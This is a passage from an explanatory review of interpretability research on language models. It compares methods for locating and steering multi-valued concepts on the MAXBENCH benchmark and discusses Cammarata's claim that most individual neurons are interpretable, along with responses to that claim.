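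Fel and colleagues tested BSFs only on image classifiers, DINOv3 and an image generator. They suspect that plain block sparsity would work poorly for language and video, where concepts may unfold over time or form hierarchies. SMixAE and MFA target language models, so they offer the closest evidence on whether larger units help with text.

### A benchmark for concepts with many values

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods for locating a concept with many values in a language model. The concepts were animals, countries, vehicles, plants, weekdays and years, and the four models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The methods included MFA and SAEs but no block-sparse featurizer.

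The test draws random points from whatever shape a method has found. For each point $s$, the researchers move the model's activation $h$ towards it,

$$h' = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha s,$$

while the model answers an ordinary, unrelated request. If the shape represents animals, the answers should mention animals, and different points should give different ones. Another language model grades the answers from 0 to 2 for mentioning the concept, fluency and following the request. A fourth score, for diversity, measures how evenly the answers cover the concept's values. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any one of them is low.

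On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the two single-direction methods averaged 0.68 and 1.04. The five *affine subspaces*, flat subspaces that need not pass through the origin, scored 1.54–1.59. Much of this advantage came from centring each subspace on the concept's average activation, and scores fell when the researchers moved the subspaces to the origin. Points scattered around the average in random directions scored 1.39 on this model, though they did much worse on the other three. An SAE's directions and a BSF's blocks both start at the origin, so either may need another unit to supply the offset.

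The researchers could fit curves only to concepts with an order. For weekdays, they used the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues. The other methods that learn from examples of the concept were trained without some of the days, so the fairer comparison is with the spline that was also fitted to incomplete data.

| Weekdays | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
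| Spline, all days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Five affine subspaces | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Better single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| SAE latents | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| MFA | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |

When every day was available, the spline performed best on Gemma-3-27B but did worse than all five affine subspaces on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama and Qwen, asking the model to mention a weekday worked better than every method.

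The main advantage of a curve is that manifold steering from Monday to Thursday is meant to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, but the benchmark's diversity score does not measure this. A method scores well if its points produce all seven days, in any arrangement, so a flat subspace that contains the ring can do as well as the ring itself. Appapogu and colleagues show that one direction is too little for a concept with many values, but not that a model's concepts are flat.

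SAEs and MFA were also at a disadvantage because they learned from general text, while the affine methods learned from sentences about the concept. After training the SAEs and MFA, the researchers picked the latents or region most closely associated with the concept. A BSF would have had the same disadvantage, because it also discovers concepts that nobody has specified in advance.

### The case for single neurons

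In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers have overlooked good units in the network itself. Cammarata claims that most individual neurons are understandable, contrary to the common view that they mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata works at Goodfire, led the 2020 study of curve detectors and co-authored *Structuring Sparsity*.

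In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, roughly 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Cammarata also reinterprets an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, pointing out that both have a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. On this view, a neuron starts with one concept and adds related ones during training, rather than combining arbitrary concepts through superposition.

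It is less clear how much has changed since earlier audits. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but warns against reading it as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the figures are not comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely. He also doubts that knowing some of what each neuron does guarantees a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination.

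Work by Arora and colleagues suggests the same conclusion as Cammarata's. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used neurons to trace circuits in language models from end to end.

All of this is compatible with manifolds. For example, four neurons might respond to curves at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each with a strength equal to the cosine of the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation, or zero if the cosine is negative. A curve at 0° gives the activity $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, one at 45° gives $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$, and one at 90° gives $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. Each neuron has a simple role, and as the curve turns, their joint activity traces a closed loop. The loop and the four neurons' responses are two descriptions of the same activity. Llama's 28 addition neurons are a real example. Each has a simple role, and their combined output represents a number as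 a point on each of several circles.

Labeling each neuron leaves out how the neurons are arranged, just as labels for "cold" and "hot" latents left out the temperature scale. Describing the loop gives the arrangement but doesn't explain which weights produce it. *Curve Circuits* explained that neuron by neuron. Much of the evidence for shapes also comes from the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. Weekdays could form a ring there whether or not the neurons that read from and write to the ring are easy to interpret individually.

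Researchers still disagree about which unit the network uses. Cammarata's essay calls a network's own mechanisms "its legible building blocks", while *Structuring Sparsity* treats the curve neurons as fragments of one manifold. Neither clean labels nor a shorter description length can settle this without evidence from later layers.
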